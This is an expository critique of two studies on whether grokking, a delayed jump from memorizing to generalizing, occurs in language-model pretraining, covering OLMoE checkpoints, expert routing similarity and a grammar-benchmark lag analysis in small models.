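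Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, claim that grokking happens in language models. They studied ten versions of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining makes only about one pass through the data, so they could not make the usual comparison of training and test accuracy. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each saved version to follow instructions and tested it on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and a scientific subject.

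They found no single delayed jump across all the data. They then grouped training texts by when the model memorized them, grouped benchmark questions by when the model began to consistently answer them correctly, and paired groups with similar content. In each of the four mathematics pairs they show, accuracy rose well after the loss had leveled off, a pattern they call local grokking.

The grouping produces much of this pattern, since questions grouped by the step at which the model starts to get them right will show a jump at that step. Li and colleagues also concentrated on texts memorized early, which makes the jump more likely to come later. They acknowledge that a low loss on text the model has not yet seen reflects a combination of things it has already learned, which earlier studies might have counted as generalization.

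The second finding concerns how OLMoE routes its inputs. The model consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each input through only a few of them. After the loss on a text had settled, related texts came to use more similar routes. This similarity correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy in all four domains, while training loss correlated with accuracy much less consistently. This suggests that a model can reorganize itself while its loss is flat. But the correlations rest on at most ten saved versions of the model, and two quantities that both change steadily over training will usually be correlated.

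In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticize the fine-tuning step because it leaves unclear whether pretraining alone caused the gains. They trained smaller models, with 35, 60 and 130 million weights, for 2,000 steps on web text and tested them on grammar. Each test item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model is right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

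To imitate training and test sets, they checked whether the phrase that decides each item, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training text. Accuracy reached 80% earlier on items whose phrase had appeared than on the others. In the 60-million-weight model, it did so 100 to 900 steps earlier, depending on the type of grammar and the run. Splitting the items at random into groups of the same sizes usually produced shorter lags.

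This design is better controlled, but the lag does not necessarily show a move from memorizing to generalizing. Phrases that appear in web text tend to contain more common words, which a model learns sooner, and the random divisions do not control for that. The researchers also counted a phrase as seen if it appeared at any point in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had begun to answer the item correctly. Only six of the benchmark's 67 grammar sets met their conditions, partly because the model learned many of the others too early or too late. Five of the six showed the lag.

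After the lag, the difference between the model's internal states for correct and incorrect sentences occupied more independent directions, so the internal changes also don't look like a switch to a more compact solution.

Both studies make it plausible that language models acquire some general abilities after they learn to fit particular texts, but neither tests whether the delay occurs because memorizing becomes more demanding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, notes that pretraining differs from grokking experiments in dataset size, weight decay and number of passes through the data. It concludes that no study has shown that the quantitative results from those experiments carry over directly to large-scale pretraining.
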